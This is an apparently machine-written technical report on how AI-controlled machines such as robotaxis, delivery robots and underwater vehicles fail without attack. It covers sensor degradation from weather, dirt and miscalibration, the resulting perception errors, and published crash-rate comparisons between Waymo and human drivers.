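# How AI-controlled machines fail: sensor degradation, faulty world models, reasoning errors, software bugs and misapplied algorithms

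## How an AI-controlled machine works and what counts as a failure

An AI-controlled machine is one whose movements depend on software that interprets its surroundings, usually with the help of a model that learned from data. Examples include robotaxis, warehouse arms, drones, pavement delivery robots and autonomous underwater vehicles. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines these systems as ones that perceive, model and act on the physical world under continuous feedback. They sometimes cause harm or stop working even though nobody has interfered with them, for example because a lens gets dirty, a map goes out of date, a programmer confuses two units, or a neural network encounters a kind of scene that its training didn't cover. This report doesn't cover deliberate attacks, such as stickers that fool a camera or forged satellite signals.

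### One cycle of a delivery robot

A delivery robot the size of a cool box might travel along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second and run through the same cycle ten times a second. These numbers are invented but typical.

The sensors measure first. A camera delivers a grid of colour values, a depth sensor delivers the distances to a few thousand points, and encoders count the turns of the wheels. Perception then turns these signals into statements about objects. A trained recogniser takes the image and the depth points and outputs something like "person, 3 metres ahead, 2 metres to the left, walking towards the robot's path at 1 metre per second". The software adds this to the world model, which is the machine's description of its surroundings: the map, its own position, the objects nearby, and rules about how such objects behave (for instance, that people keep walking in the same direction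 at the same speed). The planner calculates that the robot and the person will reach the same spot in two seconds, compares a few possible movements, and picks one that slows the robot down. The controller converts that movement into currents for the wheel motors. A tenth of a second later, when the robot has moved up to 15 centimetres, the sensors measure again.

If perception instead outputs a walking speed of zero, the planner treats the person as standing still two metres to the side, out of the robot's path. It keeps the robot at full speed, which is the right choice given its input. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that because the stages depend on one another, an error in one changes the inputs, internal states or decisions of every later stage. The loop can also correct the error if the next image yields the right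 speed, because the robot still has 1.9 seconds to brake. Repeating the loop doesn't help if the same cause spoils every image.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The robot just described is modular. Its stages are separate programs that exchange data through defined interfaces, and engineers can log that data. After a collision, they can check whether the world model included the person and, if so, what speed it recorded for them.

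In an end-to-end system, a single trained network maps sensor data to movements. Vision-language-action models are a recent form of this. They take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language ("put the parcel by the blue door") and output the movements of a wheeled base or an arm. The network may well compute something that corresponds to a pedestrian's position, but nobody has assigned that value a place in the network, so an engineer cannot read it directly. An end-to-end network can use information that a hand-made interface would have discarded, but its failures are harder to diagnose. Engineers can often use a modular robot's logs to trace a collision to one stage, whereas with an end-to-end robot they have only the input, the output and a very large number of weights.

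Machines often mix the two designs. For example, a learned network might propose movements while hand-written code blocks some of them. The stages are still useful names for the jobs any such machine has to do, whichever software does them.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, following a taxonomy by Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) applies this taxonomy to robots. A fault is a cause, such as a dirty lens or a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as a pedestrian missing from the world model. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows, such as the robot driving on instead of stopping.

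The distinction between fault, error and failure matters because a fault may never cause an error, and an error may never cause a failure. A wrong line of code in the routine for reversing downhill has no effect until the robot reverses downhill. A phantom obstacle that appears in only one image is an error, but it may never affect how the robot moves. A failure of one part also acts as a fault for the next part that depends on it, so the same event can be called a failure or a fault depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. Here, a failure pathway is the whole chain from one kind of fault to unwanted motion or an unwanted standstill of the machine.

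All of this assumes that somebody knows what the correct behaviour would have been, which is harder to establish for a robot than for a payroll program. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation* acknowledges that it can be impossible to determine the exact limits of correct behaviour for complex autonomous systems. For example, a specification may set the distance a delivery robot should keep from a toddler, but that distance may be wrong.

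### Nothing broken, and still dangerous

Two safety standards for road vehicles cover different causes of dangerous behaviour. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunction, where a component breaks or hardware or software departs from its specification. Examples include a snapped camera cable and a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by performance insufficiency, where nothing is broken but the system as designed or trained is not good enough for the situation. For example, a robot's recogniser may fail to detect people in dark coats at dusk even though every component works and the code has no errors.

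The standards do not cover pavement robots or submarines, but the distinction between malfunction and insufficiency still applies to them and determines what sort of repair can work. Redundancy helps against malfunction, because a second camera can take over when the first one fails, but it helps much less against insufficiency if both cameras feed the same recogniser. Some cases, such as dirt on a lens, are hard to classify. The dirt breaks nothing, but the sensor no longer performs as its data sheet specifies, so one can argue either that the sensor has failed or that the design should have allowed for dirt.

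To judge whether a machine is "good enough for the situation", engineers need a list of the situations it was designed for. They call this list the operational design domain, and it covers places, speeds, weather and users. The delivery robot's domain might be pavements in two mapped districts, speeds up to 6 kilometres per hour, dry weather or light rain, and temperatures above freezing. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 on the scale of the engineering society SAE, which means that they do all of the driving themselves, but only within such a domain. A machine can therefore fail in two ways in a snowstorm. It may handle snow badly although snow is within its domain, or it may keep going although snow is outside its domain, because it lacks a function that detects the limit and stops the machine.

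### A counterfactual test for telling the pathways apart

Accident reports tend to name one cause. One way to find what that leaves out is to imagine that one part of the machine had been perfect, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the failure would still have happened. This report uses that test to distinguish the failure pathways, though no standard prescribes it in this form.

In an invented case, the delivery robot approaches a hole 20 centimetres deep on a winter evening. Workers have lifted two paving slabs and strung one strand of plastic tape across the pavement. A film of road salt covers the camera lens, and the recogniser gives the tape a score of 0.35, below its threshold of 0.5, so no obstacle enters the world model. The depth sensor returns points from the bottom of the hole, but the world model can store only things that stand on the ground, and the software discards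 points below the surface as noise, as specified. The planner drives straight ahead, and the robot tips into the hole.

| Part made perfect | What changes in the invented case | Failure gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A clear image lifts the tape's score above the threshold, and the robot stops | Yes |
| Recogniser | It finds the tape even in the smeared image | Yes |
| World model | It can express "ground missing", so the depth points count as a hole | Yes |
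| Inference | Nothing: on a pavement believed to be flat and free, driving on was right | No |
| Code | Nothing: every module did what its specification said | No |
| Match between training and task | The developers had trained the recogniser on summer photographs from a campus; winter streets would probably have taught it to find the tape | Probably |

Each row covers one pathway: sensor degradation, perception errors, faults in knowledge representation, reasoning errors, software bugs and misapplied algorithms. Four of the six answers are yes or probably yes. They are compatible because a "yes" means only that this repair would have been enough, not that the part was the only thing wrong or that its maker is to blame. The answers are also not independent, since better training would have worked by improving the recogniser.

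Published accounts of real failures fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues cite a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its perception software misclassified the situation and its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Either correct perception or a planner that keeps the car still after any contact with a person would probably have prevented this. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that failures in underwater robots rarely stay within one layer, because a distorted estimate of the vehicle's state also distorts its measures of confidence, which then bias the planning. Repairing one layer may therefore not be enough. This argument is a reviewer's synthesis, and the paper gives no count of cases to support it.

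The test can miss faults when either one alone would cause the failure, a problem philosophers call overdetermination. If the planner in the invented case also has a bug that makes it ignore any obstacle thinner than five centimetres, the robot still falls with a clean lens, because the planner ignores the tape in the world model. Perfect code alone doesn't help either, because the tape never gets into the world model. The answer is therefore "no" for both parts, although both faults are real. Treating both parts as perfect at the same time solves the problem.

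Researchers can carry out such swaps in simulation. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, could control simulated robots. With only sensor readings and no resets, the strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 28% of 391 hard tasks. Giving it the exact state of every object, which comes close to perfect perception, raised the figure to 45%. Unlimited resets, which let the agent undo a mistake, raised it to 53%, and both aids together raised it to 68%. Exact state information therefore removed, on balance, about a quarter of the failures. Many of the rest had other causes, though an agent that can retry can also make up for poor perception by trial and error.

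Wang and colleagues had the agent retry 91 failures at steps that need precision, such as fitting one part tightly into another. A second attempt with neither aid solved 19% of them, compared with 21% with exact object states and 36% with resets. At coarse steps, where it is enough to get an object into a container, exact states solved 34% of 97 failures, against 14% for a second attempt without aids. Knowing where the parts are is evidently not enough to complete most precision steps. Because some failures disappear on a rerun with nothing repaired, a single successful replay is weak evidence in the counterfactual test. These results come from simulation, with one attempt per test, and AI agents rather than people labelled the step at which each attempt failed.

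Some parts of the test don't apply to an end-to-end network. Engineers can clean the lens or change the training data and run the network again, but they cannot remove the recogniser because the network has no separate one.

### How often each kind occurs

The test classifies cases but does not measure how often each kind occurs. Estimating that requires records of many deployments, including uneventful ones, and few operators publish such records.

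One of the best sources is the set of reports from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that the US National Deep Submergence Facility sends on scientific missions for 120 to 200 days a year. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, assembled the reports of about 450 deployments. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, including a change of route because of bad weather, so their term is broader than "failure" as defined above. They then used a large language model to label each event with its origin, the conditions under which it arose and its effect.

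Of 445 reviewed deployments, 253 (56.9%) had no issues before, during or after the dive. Another 168 (37.8%) deviated from the plan but still reached their goal. The crew or the vehicle aborted the other 24 dives (5.4%). In total, 43% of deployments did not go to plan, but 95% of all deployments completed their main scientific objectives.

The four origins are software, hardware, environment and human error. Software failures included duplicate processes that kept data from critical sensors from reaching the navigation system, and mistakes in parsing text. Hardware failures included ordinary wear and parts that gave way under pressure. Environmental causes included bad weather and contact with the seabed. Human errors included planning mistakes, such as survey points that did not match the places the scientists wanted to see. Thierauf and Scheutz state that no origin accounts for a majority,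 but they publish no figure for any of the four. Most events were intermittent, such as a process that crashed and restarted by itself, but in more than one in five the fault was constant.

These categories also don't correspond one-to-one with the pathways. A fogged camera window could count as hardware or as environment, and there is no separate entry for a world model that lacks a category. Dive reports are also weak evidence about causes, as the paper says. It gives the example of a sensor that keeps failing in the middle of a dive. The failures correlate with depth, which suggests a leak, but the cause may be a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time. A language model reading the reports afterwards can't run an experiment to find out.

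*Failure Rates and Failure Reduction Efforts* (2018) tabulated more than 400 Sentry dives from 2009 to 2016 and found that the main failure modes changed as the vehicle matured, which is a reason not to treat any distribution of causes as constant. In *A Survey about Faults of Robots Used in RoboCup*, Steinbauer (2013) adapted a fault taxonomy to autonomous robots and gathered information on the nature, relevance and impact of faults in robots built for RoboCup, an international competition best known for robot football. He noted that very few such studies existed. Football robots of that time were mostly research machines that their teams kept rebuilding, so the survey is a poor guide to a commercial fleet today. Studies of bugs in robot code provide much more detailed counts, but only of software faults. Nobody can yet say from field data what percentage of failures begins with a sensor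 and what percentage with the world model.

### Why recalls and investigations do not give a rate

The most detailed knowledge of how these machines fail comes from recalls and official investigations, but the number of these is a poor measure of how often the machines fail. An investigation starts with a failure that somebody noticed and thought serious, so the count leaves out near misses, errors nobody noticed and all the hours in which the machine worked. A recall notice gives the number of vehicles with the faulty part or software, which may be thousands even if the failure happened only twice.

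Compulsory crash reports are better, but they generally can't provide a crash rate on their own because they lack mileage. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, but it generally does not require them to disclose how far the vehicles drove. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimated the total distance. It divided the about 170 million miles driven by the robotaxi operator Waymo up to December 2025 by Waymo's share of all automated miles, using the average of two figures for that share (49% and 68%). This gave roughly 300 million miles. The higher share alone would give 250 million and the lower almost 350 million, so any crash rate based on the estimate is similarly uncertain.

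Reported collisions vary widely in severity. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, 40% of Waymo vehicles' collisions in Phoenix changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Researchers can calculate a crash rate where mileage is public. The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. IIHS reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

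Most of the work in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the announcement, was making automated and human crashes comparable. The study drew automated crashes from the federal reports and human crashes from state police databases. Its researchers read each incident narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 reports from 2021 to 2024 met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Waymo had 89 of these crashes. The 64 without a human driver occurred over roughly 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. The study could not calculate rates for the other companies in the sample because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage.

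Sixty-four crashes is a small sample to divide by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS warns that the sample is small. The roads also differed. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the cars kept off highways, where crashes per mile are usually rarer, and that half of their crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human ones. Avoiding highways works against Waymo in the comparison, while crashes on slow streets are milder. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the study does not show how the cars compare with an alert driver.

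Waymo's own, much larger comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, regardless of who was at fault. These figures deserve some suspicion because Waymo is assessing itself, but their direction agrees with IIHS and with insurance data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average human's car explains little of the gap.

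All of these figures count collisions regardless of cause. They include crashes in which the automated car did not fail, such as when another driver hits it at a red light, and omit failures that cause no collision, such as blocking an ambulance. A breakdown by crash type gives a somewhat better indication of how crashes happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in a comparison over 56.7 million Waymo miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. However, the IIHS study found that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though laser scanners and radar do not depend on daylight. That may simply reflect when people order taxis.

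## How sensors degrade

Every cycle of an AI-controlled machine starts with measurements, and sensor degradation is any loss in their quality. Its causes fall into four groups:

- Ageing and damage change the sensor itself, as when a bearing wears out or a stone chips the glass.
- Contamination puts something on the sensor, such as mud, frost or oil.
- A loss of calibration or time synchronisation leaves the sensor working, but the software no longer knows exactly where it points or when it measured.
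- The surroundings can block or swamp the signal, as fog, smoke and low sun do.

Maintenance can replace a worn part, wipe off mud or recalibrate a sensor whose bracket has bent, but it cannot remove fog. The causes also occur together. Rain, for example, weakens a signal in the air and leaves drops on the sensor's glass.

### Loud and silent degradation

Sensor degradation is easy to notice when the data stop or become obviously impossible, as when somebody unplugs a camera, but hard to notice when the sensor keeps delivering data that are plausible but wrong. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a collection of failures compiled by the US research organisation MITRE, includes the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. According to a preliminary analysis, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was stalling, and an automated system pushed the nose down. The system was conventional automation,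 not AI, but AI-controlled machines face the same difficulty. An aircraft can stall, so the reading was possible, and only a comparison with another sensor could have shown that it was wrong. Boeing later gave all models the feature that alerts pilots when the sensors disagree.

Missing data can also go unnoticed. A laser scanner receives no echo when its pulse goes into open sky, but also when fog absorbs the pulse on its way to a lorry. In the second case, software that treats "no echo" as "free space" will wrongly mark the lorry's position as empty. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera whose range falls from 100 to 20 metres in heavy rain. If the vehicle does not register the change, it will infer that there are no obstacles beyond 20 metres.

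### Cameras

A camera measures how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. Pixels fail with age, and the wipers that clean a lens can slowly wear its surface. In darkness the signal is too weak to distinguish from noise, and low sun can turn part of the image uniformly white. Dirt close to the lens is out of focus, so it usually appears as a blurred or dim patch.

The study by Smith and colleagues has some of the best outdoor measurements of sensor degradation. From January 2022 to March 2024, the UK's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office pointed cameras, radars and laser scanners at fixed targets up to 250 metres away, with weather instruments spread across the site. For the camera, they measured how much fine-detail contrast remained in the image. On 20 October 2022, very heavy rain reduced this contrast. Later that day, rain of less than 7 millimetres per hour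 at times reduced it more, because drops had formed on the window of the camera's housing. The effect may be larger than the published values, because Smith and colleagues left out images in which drops hid the target completely.

*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that different annotators rate the severity of the same lens obstruction differently, so any statistic on "heavy soiling" depends partly on who labelled the images.

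In factories, dust and oil vapour settle on lenses and on the parts that cameras inspect. *Outlier Detection Algorithm for Circle Fitting* (2025) describes measuring the outer diameter of workpieces, where even a small particle left after cleaning can make the software misplace an edge. The error is easy to miss because the system still outputs a diameter that is only slightly off.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo becomes a point with a distance and an intensity, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture. Lasers lose power with age, and scanners with moving parts wear. Some surfaces are hard to measure even for a new lidar in clear air. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of vehicle sensors, lists glass, water, reflectors and very dark materials as sources of missing or unusual echoes.

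Fog shows most clearly how the surroundings weaken the signal. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If fog removes the same fraction of the light in every metre, the share left after *d* metres is exp(−α*d*), where α is called the extinction coefficient. For a visibility of 100 metres, exp(−α × 100) must equal 0.05, which gives α ≈ 0.03 per metre. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses the same rule in the form α = 3 / visibility. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, so an echo from an object 50 metres away keeps

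exp(−2 × 0.03 × 50) = exp(−3) ≈ 5%

of its clear-air strength. The calculation assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, that it weakens the laser's infrared light as much as visible light, and that no scattered light finds its way back into the beam.

Whether 5% is enough depends on how far the echo in clear air exceeds the minimum the lidar needs. The model that Smith and colleagues tested can detect a surface that reflects 10% of the light, roughly a dark coat, from 220 metres away. Echoes from a surface wider than the beam weaken with the square of the distance, so at 50 metres in clear air the coat returns about (220/50)² ≈ 19 times the minimum. Five percent of that is just under the minimum, so on this rough estimate the lidar stops detecting the coat at about 50 metres in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. The range is much shorter in denser fog. *MVDFusion* cites a limit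 of 15 metres for an older Velodyne lidar at an extinction of 0.08 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 37 metres.

Fog and dust also add points that don't belong to any object. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes how, when fog surrounds the sensor, nearby droplets reflect enough light to produce a doughnut-shaped ring of points around it. In *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), researchers released dust six metres in front of a lidar, with a car and a lorry among the targets. The dust appeared as a cloud of points, the vehicles returned fewer and weaker points, and denser dust produced glare. Machines in quarries and on dry fields raise dust clouds themselves. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) reports that smoke in tunnels and underground sites reduces the number of valid returns and changes where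 they lie. Satellite positioning doesn't work there either, so it can't correct the robot when it loses track of its position.

Real fog is often patchy. *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to place fog only between the lidar and parked vehicles, and compared the strength of each ray's echo with and without it. The fog weakened each ray by a different amount, so parts of a vehicle could disappear while the rest remained. A calculation that assumes uniform fog, like the one above, can't reproduce this effect. The dataset classifies a recording as "hard" when the typical echo keeps less than 40% of its strength.

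The number of points can be an unreliable warning sign. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* cites road tests in which the number of points and their intensity dropped substantially in rain and fog. Smith and colleagues also measured weaker echoes, but the number of points on their targets rose. They suspect that water on the target scattered more light back to the sensor, and warn that the result depends on the target type and viewing angle. Their targets were highly reflective, so an ordinary pedestrian might well return fewer points. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) explains that water can also have the opposite effect, because a thin film makes a surface look darker to a lidar.

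Artificial weather also has limits. The sprinklers used for *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) produced rain of 10 millimetres per hour over up to 112 metres, but rain of 50 millimetres per hour over only 28 metres. In a real cloudburst, a car's sensors have to measure through heavy rain over a much longer distance.

### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Fog should hardly affect it, because car radars at 77 gigahertz have a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and fog droplets, which measure about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, are far too small to scatter such waves strongly. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, therefore adds fog to the camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data clean.

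Smith and colleagues found that the radar signal did fall in fog outdoors. It declined steadily through the morning of 18 March 2022, although visibility stayed about the same, and the echo from one of three targets stayed weak after the fog cleared. They attribute the decline to water building up on the sensor and the targets. FogDrive's physics is correct for the air, but its data would give a model no examples of a wet radar cover to train on.

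Heavy rain directly weakens the echo a sensor receives. When rain fell at more than 100 millimetres per hour, along with some hail, the echo from a target 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power, and almost vanished. Over the whole day, the echo lost about 0.16 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain per hour, though this linear fit was poorest at the highest rain rates.

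In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025), Kang, Hamidi and colleagues at Halmstad University and Volvo Cars measured how dirt affects radar by sending radar waves through a plastic plate spread with water, test dust or mud. Three millilitres of water weakened the signal by more than 20 decibels where the layer was thick. Dry dust weakened it by at most 3 decibels, and wet mud by between about 10 and more than 20. Mud that looked dry still weakened it by up to 3 decibels because it held some moisture.

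A radar signal passes through the dirt twice, once on its way out and once on its way back, so a loss of 6 decibels each way leaves a sixteenth of the power. Because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, this halves the detection range. By the same formula, the 3 decibels for dry dust would cut the range by roughly 30%, more than the 10% that Kang and colleagues give. Their layers were probably thicker than most real ones, because the plate lay flat for part of the tests, while water and dust tend to slide off an upright cover. *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* notes that frost and ice also weaken the signal in both directions.

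It can be hard to tell from a radar's output that the sensor is wet or muddy. The radar may still detect a lorry at the correct distance and speed, but detect a pedestrian, who reflects much less of its signal, later than usual or not at all.

### Inertial units, satellite positioning, encoders and force sensors

These sensors mostly measure the machine itself rather than its surroundings. Their typical errors follow from how they work. The numbers below are illustrative.

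An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation. Software adds up these values to calculate speed, position and heading. Age, temperature changes and vibration can shift the sensor's zero point, so that it indicates a slight acceleration while the machine moves steadily. An uncorrected shift of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the position wrong by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after 60 seconds. The calculated track still looks smooth. Such errors matter most for machines that can't correct their position by satellite, such as robots in mines or under water.

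A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. A tunnel blocks the signals, and the loss is easy to detect. A glass façade can do more harm by reflecting them, because a reflected signal arrives late and makes the satellite seem further away. The receiver may then output a position several metres off, perhaps on the wrong side of the street. Trees and the steep walls of an open-pit mine can block some satellites and leave the receiver with a poor set for calculating its position.

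A joint encoder measures the angle of a robot's joint, often by counting marks on a disc. Dirt can hide marks, and a loose coupling can let the disc slip on its shaft. A slip of half a degree moves the end of a one-metre arm by about 9 millimetres, while the encoder still indicates that the arm is in the right place. Even a working wheel encoder can give the wrong distance if a tractor's tyres spin in mud, because it counts turns that don't move the tractor.

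A force sensor usually measures how far a piece of metal bends under load. A collision can bend the metal permanently, and warming can shift the sensor's reading at zero load. If the sensor reads 2 newtons too low, a robot told to press a part with 5 newtons presses with 7. A broken wire is easier to notice, because the reading typically jumps to the end of the scale and stays there.

### Errors in direction and time

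To place a measurement in the world, the software needs the sensor's position, its orientation and the time of the measurement. Engineers determine the position and orientation by calibration. If a camera later turns half a degree to the side, and another sensor supplies the correct distance to an object 60 metres straight ahead, the software places the object 60 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.52 metres to one side. That error may be enough for the software to place a cyclist at the edge of one lane in the next lane.

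The same half degree can cause a larger error if the camera is tilted up or down and no other sensor measures distance. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the foot of an object 60 metres away appears about 1.4 degrees below the horizon. If the software takes this angle to be 0.9 degrees, it calculates a distance of about 92 metres. If it takes the angle to be 1.9 degrees, it calculates about 45 metres.

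According to FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech*, a test coordinator at IIHS noticed that a 2016 Honda Civic gave lane-departure warnings while it appeared to be in the middle of its lane. Its camera was misaligned by 0.4 degrees on the left and 0.6 degrees on the right.

Mountings move because of heat, vibration and rough handling. *RoboCap* (2026) examined 150 deployed units of a multi-camera device that records data for robot learning. Engineers had calibrated each one at room temperature, but the angles between its cameras had drifted in use. At a working distance of 0.65 metres, a shift of one pixel between two cameras changed the calculated depth by about a centimetre, enough to make a gripper miss a small part. On a car, the angles may change continuously. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) reports that they varied from frame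 to frame between two cameras mounted 1.2 metres apart on a car driving on a highway. A commercial algorithm estimated these angles from the images alone, so some of the variation may be estimation error.

Underwater sensors can also shift out of alignment. *FishSense Lite* (2026) describes a hand-held device that divers use to measure fish with a camera and a laser. The laser moved between pool sessions. When the developers recalculated a session's measurements using the same unit's next calibration, the errors tended to be larger the more the laser had turned between the two calibrations. On two field dives with calibrations at the start and end, however, distances stayed consistent to within 3.7%. The developers concluded that each dive needs its own calibration. An underwater vehicle would have to do this calibration without a diver's help.

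A cross-check between two sensors can pass even when one of them is wrong. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, built six identical rigs, each with a camera and a lidar mounted on precisely machined metal parts. Standard calibration placed the lidar on average 7.6 millimetres from its true position, and the error differed from unit to unit. The vertical angles of the laser beams were slightly wrong, and the calibration compensated by shifting the lidar's estimated position until its data matched the camera's. Correcting the beam angles reduced the average error to 3.0 millimetres. The corrections still worked after two lidars swapped places, which indicates that the beam errors came from the lidars and not the rigs. The experiment did not show that these errors grow with age, and a few millimetres rarely matter to a car.

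Timing errors cause position errors when something moves. If an object approaches at a steady 25 metres per second and the software stamps its measurement 50 milliseconds too late, the software places the object 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 metres too far away, because the object has moved that much closer by the stamped time. For a delivery robot approaching a wall at 1.5 metres per second, the same delay causes an error of only 7.5 centimetres. Turning adds to the error. A machine that rotates at 30 degrees per second turns 1.5 degrees in 50 milliseconds, which shifts the measured position of an object 60 metres away sideways by about 1.6 metres.

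A timing delay causes no position error while the machine and its surroundings stand still, so a test in a parked vehicle can't reveal it. Good equipment keeps the delay well below 50 milliseconds. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers gave cameras and lidars a common clock, photographed a clock display and compared the time in the picture with the recorded time. The difference was below 10 milliseconds, which means a position error of at most 25 centimetres at 25 metres per second. A delay causes the same position error whether it comes from hardware or code.

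### Is fog a fault, an insufficiency or a limit of the domain?

Suppose a car's lidar fails to detect a person in a dark coat 55 metres away in fog with 100-metre visibility. There are three ways to describe this failure, and who should fix it depends on which description is used.

The lidar is intact in fog and meets its specification, which gives its range in clear air. A second identical lidar would fail in the same fog, so calling the fog a sensor fault wrongly assigns the problem to the manufacturer or the workshop. The term does fit the water that fog leaves on the sensor's window, which the manufacturer can tackle with a heater, a coating or a wiper.

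If the operational design domain includes such fog, the failure is a performance insufficiency, and the developer has to address it, for example by adding a radar or making the car drive more slowly. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 72 kilometres per hour, which is about as far as this lidar can detect the coat. At 54 kilometres per hour it needs 30 metres. A delivery robot at walking pace stops within a metre or two, so the same fog hardly makes it more dangerous.

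If the domain excludes the fog, the operator must not send the car out in it, and a car already on the road must detect the fog and stop safely. Smith and colleagues studied whether a weather measurement can define when a sensor stops being trustworthy. Even with five rain instruments on one small site, the rain rate on 20 October was uncertain by up to about 20 millimetres per hour. The sensors also reacted differently to the same weather, and all three types took time to recover after the heavy rain had ended. A weather service can therefore report acceptable conditions while drops still obscure the camera's view. Smith and colleagues conclude that operators who rely on weather data alone would have to set very cautious limits at first. The alternative is a car that assesses the state of its own sensors, a function that the developer must again build.

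The second and third descriptions are the useful ones for fog in the air, and the choice between them depends on the limits written down beforehand. "Light fog permitted" is too vague to decide the matter after a crash, because one reader may consider 100 metres of visibility light fog and another may consider it dense. A limit in metres of visibility, combined with a maximum speed, at least makes clear who should have acted.

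## How degraded signals become perception errors

A degraded signal affects a machine's movements through perception, whose statements about objects can be wrong in five ways:

- Missed object: a real object never enters the world model.
- False object: the world model contains an object that doesn't exist.
- Wrong class: the software takes a cyclist for a pedestrian.
- Wrong position or speed: the software places a car in the wrong lane, or records a moving car as standing still.
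- Lost track: the software registers an object and later drops it, although it is still there.

A single error can fall into more than one category. In most tests, a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real object enough, so a badly misplaced box is scored as both a missed object and a false detection.

These errors can also happen with clean, working sensors. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stationary robotaxi belonging to Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US road safety regulator, a stationary or barely moving Zoox vehicle could set off without continuing to detect a person lying in certain positions next to it. This is a lost track, and the filing mentions no sensor fault.

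### From a smeared image to a wrong statement

The early layers of a camera detector respond to small patterns such as edges and patches of texture. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, such as a leg or a wheel. The network outputs coordinates for many candidate boxes in the image, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each class in each box. The software discards boxes with scores below a threshold and passes the rest on.

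Fog and blur reduce contrast, so the early layers respond less to the outline of a pedestrian in a dark coat. If this lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.8 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the software discards the box, and the planner receives the same information as it would on an empty road. False objects appear when a reflection on wet asphalt or noise in a dark image resembles the edges of a real object. In lidar data, a dense cloud of spray can produce a cluster of points about the size of a small car.

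A detector is likely to misclassify an object when the sensor data shows its outline but not its details. For example, it may detect a large vehicle but confuse a bus with a lorry. These errors matter most if the software uses an object's class to predict its movement. Before the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the software kept changing its classification of the victim (see the next section).

A bounding box whose lower edge is a few pixels too high can distort a single camera's distance estimate, as can a tilted camera. Small position errors can cause large speed errors. If the position error changes by half a metre between two images a tenth of a second apart, the calculated speed is wrong by 5 metres per second. Trackers reduce this error by averaging over several images, but averaging also makes them slower to detect real braking.

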